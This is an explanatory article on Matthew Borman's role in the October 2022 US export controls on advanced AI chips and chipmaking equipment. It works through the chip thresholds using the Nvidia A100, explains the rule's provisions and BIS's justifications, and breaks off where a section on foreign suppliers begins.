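# Matthew Borman and the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips

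## What did the October 2022 rule restrict, and what was Borman's job?

Matthew S. Borman is an American lawyer who worked at the US Department of Commerce for more than thirty years. In October 2022 he was the senior career official for export controls at its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes and administers US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. On October 7, BIS released a rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Federal Register published it on October 13 as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It was an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented, but BIS could revise it afterwards.

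Borman is associated with the rule because he helped run the branch of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that issued it, though his superiors signed it and presented it to the public. His official BIS biography, *Matthew S. Borman*, credits him with overseeing "sweeping national security controls to counter China's military-civil fusion strategy", the Chinese state policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. That phrase covers more than twenty years of work and does not single out any one rule.

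### Career and chain of command

Borman joined Commerce in 1992 as an attorney in the office that gives BIS legal advice on export controls, and he rose to acting chief of the office's enforcement and litigation division. In 2001 he became deputy assistant secretary for export administration, the post he still held in October 2022. In early 2024, BIS promoted him to the new position of principal deputy assistant secretary, with two deputies under him. According to the trade newsletter WTTL, one handled licensing and outreach and the other analysis and the writing of regulations.

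Two political appointees ranked above Borman in 2022. Under Secretary Alan Estevez headed the bureau, and Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, was Borman's direct superior. Kendler had taken up her post on December 20, 2021, after it had been vacant for about seventeen months, according to CM Trade Law's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022).

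The 2012 version of *Bureau of Industry and Security*, a Department of Commerce organization order, sets out who does what in the bureau. The under secretary determines policy. The assistant secretary directs the export control programs and the issuing of regulations under them. The deputy assistant secretary carries out whatever duties the assistant secretary assigns, and fills in during the assistant secretary's absence. Below them, the Office of Exporter Services drafts changes to the regulations. On paper, Borman, as deputy assistant secretary, had a lot to manage but could not set policy by himself.

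Borman still had broad responsibilities. Akin (2025), the law firm that later hired him, says they included the offices for national security policy, foreign policy and technology evaluation, and the process for adding foreign organizations to the Entity List, the BIS list of parties to which exports need a license. Akin had an incentive to describe its new hire favorably, but its list of offices largely matches the Commerce order.

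The second Trump administration asked Borman to resign in February 2025. Alper and Freifeld of Reuters reported the request, citing three people familiar with the matter, and The Korea Times (2025) carried the story the same month. The first Reuters version said he had "helped lead" efforts to curb China's access to chips and the equipment to make them. A longer version, *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*, said he was forced out and described him as having "helped execute" such initiatives.

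Former colleagues were upset by Borman's departure. Bill Reinsch, who once held a senior export control post at BIS, called him "indispensable" in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Reinsch credited him with leading the rules against Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Borman joined Akin as senior counsel in May 2025. He is also a non-resident expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

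### The chip control, worked through for the Nvidia A100

US export controls work mainly by requiring exporters to get a license from BIS before sending certain items to certain places or users, or for certain uses. BIS lists sensitive items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The October 2022 rule added entry 3A090 for advanced chips and required a license to send them to China.

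A chip falls under 3A090 only if it reaches both of these limits:

- it can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions but leaving out traffic to volatile memory;
- its operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, come to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. AI chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a raw count of operations would depend on the number format. Multiplying the count by bit length makes it comparable across formats.

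The Bureau of Industry and Security also specified how to calculate the rate. It is the theoretical maximum with every processing unit running at once, taken from the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If different formats give different products, the rule uses the highest. It counts only figures for dense matrices and disregards the doubled figure that manufacturers often print for sparse matrices, where the chip gains speed by skipping zeros.

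Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip of the time, shows how this works. NVIDIA gives paired figures in its datasheet, such as 624 and 1,248 TOPS for 8-bit integers. Slides on the A100 from ALCF (2021), the computing facility of a US national laboratory, label the lower figure of such a pair as dense and the higher as sparse. The dense figures for four formats give these products:

| Number format | Bits | Trillion operations per second | Bits × TOPS |
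|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 32-bit floating point | 32 | 19.5 | 624 |
| 64-bit floating point (tensor cores) | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |

The highest product, 4,992, is 4 percent above the limit. NVLink, which connects A100s to each other, carries 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit, and the chip's PCIe connection adds 64 more. (The A100 moves data to its own memory at 1,555 gigabytes per second or more, but that traffic does not count.) Because the A100 reached both limits, exporting it to China required a license.

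This close fit looks deliberate. TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China* reported that the US government had already told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a license to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China or Russia. According to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100*, the notice also covered future chips above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", and Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in expected quarterly sales was at risk. For the A100, the October rule therefore turned a requirement on one company into a published standard for every exporter.

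A chip had to reach both limits, so one with the A100's full computing power but connections of 500 gigabytes per second would have fallen outside 3A090. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers, circuit assemblies and components that contained controlled chips. BIS also created a lower tier for chips with 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second. A chip in that tier did not automatically need a license for export to China, but it could need one if the seller knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer.

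### Supercomputers, tools and factories

The supercomputer control is an end-use control, which means it depends on what the exporter knows about where the item is going. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 in single precision (32-bit), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Reaching 100 double-precision petaflops takes about 5,100 A100s, at the 19.5 teraflops each listed in Nvidia's datasheet. The space would fit 400 racks of the size BIS gave as an example, covering 6,400 square feet of floor.

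An exporter needed a license if it knew that a listed chip or computer would go into such a machine in China, or into a component for one. Anyone supplying listed items to repair or maintain such a machine there also needed a license.

For chipmaking, BIS used both methods. It added entry 3B090 to the control list to cover eleven kinds of deposition equipment, which lays down the thin metal films that connect a chip's transistors. The specifications are narrow; one, for example, covers machines that fill gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void wider than 3 nanometers.

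The factory control was far broader in what it caught. It applied to *any* item under US export jurisdiction, down to ordinary spare parts, if the exporter knew that the item would help to develop or produce chips at a factory in China making any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors or at a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
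- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less.

Non-planar transistors have a channel that rises above the surface of the silicon, which lets manufacturers pack them more tightly. The logic criterion joins its two conditions with "or", so it covers non-planar designs at any node. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of October 7, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the conditions as if a chip had to meet both, but exporters must follow the regulation.

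An exporter that did not know whether a Chinese chip factory made anything above these thresholds faced a narrower license requirement, but it still needed a license for listed production equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS also required a license for any item that would help China build specified types of chipmaking equipment.

Under these end-use controls, BIS could notify a particular company that a sale to a particular customer needed a license because of the risk of diversion. Only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, Borman's post, could give or direct such a notice. If he gave it orally, a written notice had to follow within two working days.

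### Foreign-made goods, American people and 28 Chinese organizations

BIS used foreign direct product rules to cover chips that factories outside the United States make to American designs or with American tools, because controls on exports from the United States would not have covered them. These rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. BIS wrote two new rules of this kind and expanded a third.

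Under the new rule for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip came under US control if it met three conditions: specified US technology or software was used to make the chip or major equipment in the factory that produced it; the chip reached the 3A090 limits; and the seller knew that it was going to China or into a listed product bound for China. The same test applied to computers containing such chips. BIS offered a voluntary model certificate that suppliers could use to tell customers that an item might be covered.

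The same provision also covered exports from China. A company headquartered there needed a license to send out the production technology for a chip above the limits if it had used US-controlled software to develop that technology. This affected Chinese designers who wanted a foreign factory to make their chips. The other new rule applied the foreign-product approach to items for Chinese supercomputers.

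The U.S. persons control covered goods outside U.S. jurisdiction. American citizens, residents and companies needed a license to ship such goods to a Chinese factory above the chipmaking thresholds, to arrange their shipment, or to service them there. For equipment matching 3B090, they needed a license whatever the factory produced. An American engineer therefore needed a license to maintain even a wholly foreign-made machine at an advanced Chinese plant.

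The expanded foreign direct product rule applied to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. They included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology, the server maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. According to the rule's preamble, they were listed between 2015 and 2021, but the entries themselves date from 2001, for Northwestern Polytechnical University, to August 2022, for an aerospace research institute. All 28 already needed licenses for every item under US jurisdiction. For these buyers, the rule extended that jurisdiction to foreign goods made with specified US technology, regardless of the goods' performance. A modest chip that another Chinese customer could buy freely might need a license if Sugon ordered it.

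### Dates, license decisions and temporary relief

BIS phased in the controls over two weeks. The equipment entry and the factory control took effect on October 7, 2022, the day of release. The U.S. persons control followed on October 12. The chip and computer entries, the supercomputer control, the foreign direct product rules and the restrictions on the 28 organizations took effect on October 21. Goods that newly required a license could still be delivered without one if they were already in transit on October 7 and arrived before November 7.

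BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed a reason to approve. It made an exception for chipmaking items going to users in China that were headquartered in the United States or in two groups of allied and partner countries. Officials would decide those cases individually, based on the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. A foreign-owned memory factory in China might therefore keep receiving tools, while a Chinese-owned competitor with the same production line could expect a refusal. The exception did not cover advanced chips, so an American company that wanted A100s for its own offices in China still faced the presumption of denial.

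BIS expected the whole rule to add about 1,700 license applications a year, including 1,600 from the controls on advanced chips and computers, 25 from the factory control, and five from the U.S. persons control.

Many companies were also using China to assemble or test products for sale elsewhere. BIS issued a temporary general license for them, a blanket permission that ran from October 21, 2022 to April 7, 2023. It let companies headquartered outside China and other countries of concern continue to assemble, inspect, test and distribute the controlled chips and computers in China, provided the final customer was outside China. Under the rule as written, the same work would need individual licenses after April 7.

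## What is known of Borman's part in drafting and explaining the rule?

As assistant secretary, Thea Kendler signed and formally issued the October 2022 rule. There is less evidence of Borman's part, and it consists of a notice he signed the same day, an official account of how BIS drafted its chip rules, statements by colleagues and reporters, and one set of his own slides.

### Names on the documents

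The Bureau of Industry and Security listed two contacts on the rule's first page. Questions about license requirements went to Eileen Albanese, director of the Office of National Security and Technology Transfer Controls. Questions about the 28 Chinese organizations went to the chair of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides who goes on the Entity List. Borman was not listed, but according to Akin he was responsible for both national security policy and the Entity List process, so both contacts probably answered to him. Albanese managed the processing of semiconductor licenses in a career of nearly three decades, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025).

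Borman signed a companion document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022). It explained how the public could join an hour-long call on October 13, at which Estevez and Kendler would present the rule. The notice reached the Federal Register at 11:15 a.m. on October 7, the same time as the rule. Most of it is practical, but it also includes an eight-point summary of the controls and a short rationale that China could use advanced computing for weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses.

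A brief official explanation of the rule went out under Borman's name on the first day. But much of its wording closely follows the rule's own summary, and signing a notice about a conference call is weak evidence that he designed the rule.

The rule also gave Borman's post sole authority over license notices to individual companies, but that authority concerns applying the rule and does not show who wrote it. In a question for the October 13 briefing, an exporter asked about Nvidia's August notice. Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had issued any specific letters, so her answer does not show who signed them.

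### Who writes a BIS rule

The drafters work in the Regulatory Policy Division of the Office of Exporter Services. In ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* (2022), the firm's lawyers called the regulatory policy team "the people who write the BIS regulations" and said they now understood why the team had been so hard to reach for the previous two weeks. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a later BIS slide deck by Monroy, Chamberlain and colleagues, lists one of the division's analysts under Exporter Services. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *RAPTAC / Regulations and Procedures Roundup* identifies Hillary Hess as the division's director and reports that she briefed an advisory committee on forthcoming rules.

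It is uncertain whether Exporter Services reported to Borman in October 2022. Akin did not include it among the offices it said he had overseen, but the contact person on the notice he signed was Karen Nies-Vogel, the director of Exporter Services, which suggests that some of the office's work was issued through him. After his promotion in early 2024, one of his new deputies took charge of writing regulations, which put the drafters in his chain of command. They may well have been there before, since under the 2012 Commerce order the assistant secretary could assign him any duties she chose.

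The fullest account of the drafting is in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the rule in spring 2022. They used information that the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had provided in January. They also used public comments on emerging and foundational technologies that BIS had collected in 2018.

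BIS then looked for technical help, including from semiconductor specialists at the Department of Energy. It talked to experts in federal agencies and companies to settle the specifications for the control list. It also consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, made up of industry and government representatives, on how to limit disruption to the market.

Before BIS could publish, the draft had to go through the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. That office asked the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury to review the text. GAO lists all six as reviewers but gives the job of drafting to Commerce alone. (Its account covers the October 2022 rule and two revisions from October 2023 together, so some of the consultation may belong to the later rules.)

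The push for the rule came at least partly from above Borman. Besides the information from the National Security Council, there was a review of China policy that Estevez had announced to Congress in July 2022. On October 27, at an event held by the Washington think tank CNAS, he described the rule as part of that review (transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

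Career staff still had to turn the aim of restricting China's AI and supercomputing into a chip threshold, a definition of a supercomputer and three foreign direct product rules, and fit them into the existing regulations. Borman had the background for this work, but GAO attributes its account to "BIS officials" and does not identify who drafted which parts.

### What colleagues and reporters credit him with

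In a profile by Service to America Medals, an awards program for federal employees, Estevez said that once leaders have set a strategy, "Matt is the very next person you talk to" about how to carry it out. He was describing Borman's work in general. Estevez had good reason to rely on him. At the October 2022 think tank event, Estevez said he was "not an export control lawyer," while Borman had worked as one for eight years before moving to BIS.

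Estevez ran the bureau while it drafted the rule, so he knew who did what. But he was praising a subordinate for a prize, and elsewhere in the profile he said Borman had "driven virtually every significant export control policy program" of the past twenty years. His more modest remark, that other people handled the strategy and Borman's job was to make it work, is easier to believe. The Commerce order divides the work the same way.

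Service to America Medals came closest to crediting him with the chip controls. In its profile of him, it described the effort to cut China off from advanced chips and limit its military AI, then added, "That, too, is under Borman's guidance." The sentence is in the present tense, and the profile gives his title as principal deputy assistant secretary, a post that did not exist until 2024. By then BIS had revised the October 2022 rule twice. "Guidance" could mean that he drafted the original rule, supervised the people who did, or ran the licensing afterwards.

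Most of the profile is about Russia. It credits Borman with quickly assembling a coalition of 36 countries behind the controls that followed the invasion of Ukraine. Mark Gitenstein, the US ambassador to the European Union, said this "had never been done before". When Estevez was asked in October 2022 how the United States would bring the Netherlands and Japan along on the chip rule, he listed himself, the national security adviser, the commerce secretary, White House staff and Kendler as the people working on it, but not Borman. The list was offhand, and Borman may have been working on the talks all the same.

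Alper and Freifeld's phrase "helped lead" and the phrase "helped execute" in the longer Reuters story, which Air Freight News carried, both describe Borman's work during Trump's first term as well as Biden's, so neither is specifically about the October 2022 rule. "Helped execute" fits better with Estevez's account. The Korea Times wrote that Borman played a "key role in implementing" such export controls, but it cited Reuters on his dismissal and may have taken this description from Reuters too.

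After Borman left, former officials who spoke to Export Compliance Daily praised his skill with regulations. Meghan Harris, who held senior posts at BIS and the National Security Council in Trump's first term, called him and his colleagues "highly expert technical reg writers" when discussing who would revise a later AI chip rule, from January 2025. Reinsch credited Borman with leading the rules against Russia, but nobody in the article said he led the October 2022 rule.

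His biographies are weaker evidence, because employers and event hosts write them to impress. "Oversaw," in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) line on military-civil fusion, could mean anything from drafting to supervising. Akin wrote that he "led virtually every significant U.S. export control policy program" over twenty years, but the wording is so close to Estevez's tribute that the two should count as one piece of evidence. The University of Maryland's speaker page, *Mattew [sic] Borman*, makes the most explicit claim, that he "developed and implemented" policies on advanced integrated circuits and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Those are the two subjects of the October 2022 rule, though other BIS rules also covered them.

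CSIS took a different approach and listed the significant export control policies in which he played a central role:

- coordinating restrictions on Russia with other countries;
- strengthening controls shared with key technology suppliers;
- drafting the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law on which BIS's controls rest;
- easing exports of military parts to allies;
- recasting strategic trade relations with India;
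- enabling trade with private businesses in Cuba.

Borman's short biography does not mention the October 2022 rule. Its item on technology suppliers may refer to later agreements with allies on chipmaking tools, but the rule itself was unilateral. The omission does not prove that he had little to do with the rule. Still, this was probably the best-known export control of his last years in government, and leaving it out would be odd if he had been its main author.

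### What Borman said about it in office

No public remark by Borman on the rule is known from the weeks after its release. His superiors explained it instead. The text of the October 13 briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), contains only her remarks, and she mentioned having received more than 100 written questions. Estevez spoke on October 27. On November 2, Kendler took questions on the rule from the technical advisory committee that BIS consults on its drafts.

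The bureau's main annual conference, Update, took place too early in 2022 to help explain the October rule. In her speech there (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*), Raimondo was still urging Congress to fund the CHIPS Act, which became law that August.

Borman's only surviving explanation of the rule is *Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Updates* (Borman, 2023), a slide deck dated August 9, 2023, ten months after the rule's release. It has seven terse slides on the Russia controls and seven on the October 2022 rule. A copy is on a Singapore government file server, but the slides do not identify the event, and there is no record of what he said aloud.

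In his slides on the China controls, Borman said the rule's objective was to restrict the items needed for "leading edge AI model training and supercomputing" and for leading-edge logic and memory chips. The first part is more specific than the rule's own summary, which doesn't mention AI. He gave no military aim in the slides, although the notice he signed in 2022 had mentioned China's military modernization. For the Russia controls, he gave the aim of impairing Russia's ability to build and field weapons in Ukraine.

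Borman described the foreign direct product rule for the 28 Chinese organizations as "much like Huawei", referring to the telecom company that BIS had already placed under a similar rule. Both rules covered the same kinds of transactions with the listed buyers. The main difference he noted was in the technology involved. The new rule used the control list's information security entries, while the Huawei rule used its telecommunications entries.

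Borman began his explanation of the U.S. persons control with its legal basis, activities that could support weapons of mass destruction. He summed up the required state of mind as "Knowledge or don't know", meaning the control also covered an American who could not tell whether a Chinese factory made chips above the thresholds.

The slides also note that BIS extended the rule to Macau in January 2023. The comment period, originally due to end on December 12, 2022, closed on January 31, 2023, and BIS received 43 responsive comments raising about 50 issues. Borman gave no figure for the effect of the chip controls, although he reported a 60 percent fall in exports of key microelectronics to Russia. He assessed the chip controls after leaving government, in remarks reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025).

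Borman's slides listed BIS's next step as "drafting rule to respond to comments with revisions as warranted". BIS released two revised rules on October 17, 2023, about ten weeks after the date on the slides.

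## How did BIS justify the rule?

The official justification for the chip controls was mostly about the Chinese military, though Borman's 2023 slides gave no military aim for them. BIS made its case in the rule's preamble, the explanatory text before the regulation. Over the next four weeks, Kendler and Estevez repeated this case in public and added to it.

The preamble spreads its reasoning over several sections. Put in order, the argument runs:

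1. China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to watch its own citizens.
2. Because of military-civil fusion, a seller often cannot tell whether a Chinese purchase will end up in military hands.
3. Controls that apply only when the seller knows of a military use therefore miss many of the sales that matter.
4. So the license requirement has to cover the whole country, whoever the buyer is.

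### How well BIS supported each step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) best evidence concerned supercomputers, where it could cite its own Entity List decisions. In 2015 it listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three supercomputing centers. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two machines that BIS said were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS listed five more organizations in 2019 over military ties and work on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. It added another seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programs. Those 16 are more than half of the 28 organizations the rule singled out. But the preamble only restates the earlier findings, with little of the evidence behind them.

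BIS also quoted the 2021 threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies said they expected China to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. That explains BIS's worry about nuclear modeling, but it doesn't show that the modeling needed chips as fast as the A100.

The preamble gives little evidence for its claims about AI. It lists electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming as uses, but doesn't name a Chinese system that relies on such chips. It gives no example of surveillance either, although the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii are among the 28. In her October 13 briefing, Kendler quoted a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI that called AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology". The quotation supports the idea that AI *can* have military uses, which few people would dispute. Kendler also mentioned disinformation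 campaigns, a danger that the preamble leaves out.

BIS spent very little of the preamble on the second and third steps, and used them to defend the U.S. persons control, not the chip control. Earlier restrictions on Americans' help with foreign weapons programs generally applied only if the American knew about the weapons. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made this harder to know and so weakened the restrictions. It cited no seller who had been misled. For chips, it mentioned a "historical precedent" of Chinese designs going to the military, again without an example.

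Gregory Allen gave a better justification for the rule in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022. In 2015, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and other military supercomputer centers. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the banned chips, and NUDT used them to build new supercomputers. In Allen's view, the Biden administration had decided that, because of China's military-civil fusion, it could realistically keep such chips from the Chinese military only by ending all sales to China.

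An obvious alternative was to inspect the buyers. Estevez told the CNAS audience on October 27 that China had not cooperated with these inspections, and that BIS had one export control officer in Beijing, with support from other agencies. A second rule, released the same day as the chip rule, let BIS move companies toward the Entity List when their government blocked inspections. The difficulty of inspecting buyers would have strengthened the case for a countrywide control, but the chip rule's preamble doesn't make that argument.

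Kendler made the fourth step explicit when she spoke to the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on November 2. She said the controls covered every organization in China above the thresholds, whether or not it was on the Entity List, because of military-civil fusion and the threat from "any use" of these technologies.

The factory and supercomputer controls still depend on what the seller knows, but the seller now has to find out how advanced a factory is, or how powerful a computer is, instead of who will use the output. That is usually easier, but it can still be difficult. When exporters asked about supercomputers whose floor space was not public, Kendler advised them to seek guidance from BIS.

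### Why equipment and people as well as chips

A control on finished chips alone would have left China free to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips "indigenously" would itself be contrary to US interests. It argued that smaller transistors make chips faster and more efficient and let them store more data. It noted that one new transistor design allowed 50 percent faster operation and resisted radiation, which is useful in military and commercial satellites.

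There was also a commercial reason to control both. After the August letters to Nvidia and AMD, critics had warned that Chinese chip designers would pick up the customers the American companies lost. Allen of CSIS thought this concern was reasonable but that the October rule addressed it, because Chinese designers now also faced limits on design software, foreign factories and chipmaking tools.

When the White House chose which technology to restrict, it considered how easily China could replace it. A week before the rule came out, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council said at a Brookings event that it made no sense to restrict technology that a country could copy overnight or that a foreign competitor would sell instead (transcript in *Global China*, 2022). Chipmaking tools were hard to copy, and Estevez told CNAS that only American companies made the 11 or so tools on the new list.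 He said BIS had restricted components to slow China's efforts to build its own tools.

BIS said less about why it controlled memory chips. When exporters asked why the factory control covered logic chips and NAND and DRAM memory, Kendler replied that these chips had the most national security applications, but the uses she then listed were for logic chips.

BIS had to link its control on U.S. persons to weapons because the Export Control Reform Act requires the government to control what Americans do in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. The act doesn't list repairing chipmaking machines, so BIS reasoned that the machines could make advanced chips, which could run simulations used to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. This reasoning is plausible for some chips, but the control also covers an American who services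 a flash memory line that supplies phone makers.

Estevez said more bluntly at CNAS that he had the authority, and that letting Americans help China make the highest-end chips "just doesn't seem right to us". He did not know how many Americans had left their jobs because of the rule, and said he had not been trying to go after "the billing clerk". On November 2, Kendler confirmed that clerical work generally did not need a license.

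### Why BIS acted alone and took comments afterwards

In the preamble, BIS describes the chip and equipment controls as unilateral and promises to replace them if an international export control group adopts its own. Kendler acknowledged that multilateral controls work better. She said BIS would propose its equipment specifications in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where more than forty countries coordinate export controls.

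The risk of going first came mainly from the Netherlands and Japan. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, pointed out that toolmakers there could develop equipment without US technology and sell it to China. Estevez accepted at CNAS that they might do so in time, but expected an agreement first. He said allies had wanted to see that the United States had "skin in the game", and called the rule a "down payment". In its October 7 press release, BIS said that the Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but not that they had agreed.

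BIS gave separate reasons for bypassing two procedures that include public comment. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out a process, including a comment period, for controlling emerging and foundational technologies. BIS declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, also normally requires notice and comment. BIS relied on an exemption from that requirement in the 2018 act and on another for military and foreign affairs functions, so it did not need to show urgency. Because BIS did not have to give notice, it also did not have to analyze the rule's effect on small businesses.

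The claim of urgency is not very convincing. BIS had been working on the rule since spring, and when the CNAS moderator asked why it had not waited for the Dutch and Japanese, Estevez said, "The timing just worked out, frankly." The risk of stockpiling would have been a better reason, but BIS didn't make that argument in the preamble. Allen wrote for CSIS that China had already been buying chipmaking equipment far beyond expected demand because it saw controls coming. A published proposal would have given buyers a list of what to stockpile and several more months to buy it.

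BIS asked for comments after issuing the rule, including on whether the chip control should be broader. At the November meeting, Kendler also asked for views on the scope of the toolmaking control and on whether exporters needed more guidance on checking their customers.

### Did BIS weigh the economic cost?

Estevez told CNAS that the rule was not about the "economic destruction of China" and that "we do not balance trade with national security". He said that nobody had ever asked him to balance the two, and that he did not coordinate with his trade counterpart at Commerce before acting. A week later, Kendler said the rule rested on national security and foreign policy interests, "not economic considerations".

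Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Export Control Reform Act. Under the Act's statement of policy, in the official text on govinfo, the United States will use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". That means the American economy, and the government can consider the impact and still impose the controls. Still, the preamble estimates the number of extra license applications but not the sales that American companies would lose.

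BIS gave more weight to commerce than Estevez's line suggests. It issued the temporary license for supply chains, and Kendler said it had drawn the controls narrowly to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". Estevez himself said there was no point in stopping an American company from selling something available everywhere.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, asked Estevez whether BIS weighed the damage to China's economy if that damage was foreseeable and perhaps greater than the damage to its military. Estevez replied that it could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He then argued that the damage was small, since China could still make chips for car airbags, and said the United States was not seeking to decouple the two economies.

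### Denying military uses or keeping a lead

Three weeks before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a September 16 speech. He said the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He did not limit this to military chips. He also said the controls on Russia had shown that export controls could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent transfers. At Brookings, Chhabra called the new goal "absolute advantage" and cited both large language models and weapons development as reasons for restricting AI chips.

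The preamble doesn't mention keeping a lead, but Kendler explicitly connected the rule to Sullivan's speech on October 13. She summarized his new approach, including the phrase about the lead, and said, "That is what the measures we are implementing with this rulemaking seek to accomplish." BIS posted her text two weeks later, but listeners noticed the line at once. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), a law firm advisory dated October 13, quotes it, and AJOT's *Biden’s Chip Export Controls Designed to Give US an Advantage, Official Says* opens with it. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called Sullivan "an architect" of the controls.

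On a narrow reading of the rule, BIS wanted to keep chips from China's military, and slower civilian computing was a side effect because BIS couldn't tell military buyers from civilian ones. On a broader reading, BIS also wanted to slow Chinese computing. Sheehan (2022) took the broader view in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, writing that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make semiconductors.

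The controls on finished chips fit the narrow reading fairly well. The thresholds were high enough that most chips were not covered, including powerful game console chips that lacked fast connections to other chips. The controls also applied by location, even to American companies in China. (Kendler's briefing implied that the exception for American and allied companies covered finished chips too, which it did not.) Including American companies makes more sense if the fear is that chips in China will leak to the military than if the aim is only to hold back Chinese companies.

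The chipmaking controls are harder to explain that way. They cut off supplies to a factory based on what it could make, regardless of who bought the chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had begun mass production at 14 nanometers only that year, eight years after Intel. Allen of CSIS read the rule as an attempt to shut that line down and push China's capabilities below their existing level. BIS also treated factories differently depending on who owned them, possibly because it trusted a South Korean owner more than a Chinese one to turn away military customers. That would not explain the control on toolmaking, though. When the advisory committee asked about its scope, Kendler said the intent was "to restrict Chinese domestic SME companies" (makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment), without mentioning whom they supplied.

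The two aims are compatible if a technological lead counts as national security, as Sullivan said it did. Estevez could then sincerely deny an economic aim while his agency held back a whole industry. But almost any restriction on Chinese computing would count as a security measure under that definition, so Estevez's assurance that the rule was purely about security gives little indication of how far BIS would go.

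Estevez's remarks at CNAS fit both a military justification for the rule and Sullivan's aim. He described the rule as aimed at the chips needed for the best sensors and precision weapons, but he also said that "we've slowed them down enough" for now and that the United States had to keep advancing. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the chip threshold would rise as the best chips of the day became ordinary, Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was. With a fixed limit, the gap between the permitted chips and the best ones widens every year, as Sullivan's aim requires. To defend a fixed limit on military grounds alone, BIS would have to show that a chip at the 2022 limit remains dangerous long after it has stopped being advanced.

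## What did early critics say, and how have BIS and Borman answered?

Companies that sold to China, lawyers who had to interpret the October 2022 rule, and the Chinese government all objected to it. BIS answered public comments in the two revised rules of October 17, 2023. One covered chips and supercomputers, and the other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking tools. BIS summarized the comments without naming the commenters.

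Borman gave his own answers in 2025, after leaving government. In June he discussed the controls in the CSIS podcast *Export Controls to Secure U.S. Innovation featuring Matthew Borman*. In August he wrote an essay with Navin Girishankar, who heads CSIS's economic security and technology department. By then Borman was also working for Akin, a law firm whose clients include exporters, so he had an interest in serving those clients as well as in defending his record.

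### Would foreign suppliers take the business?

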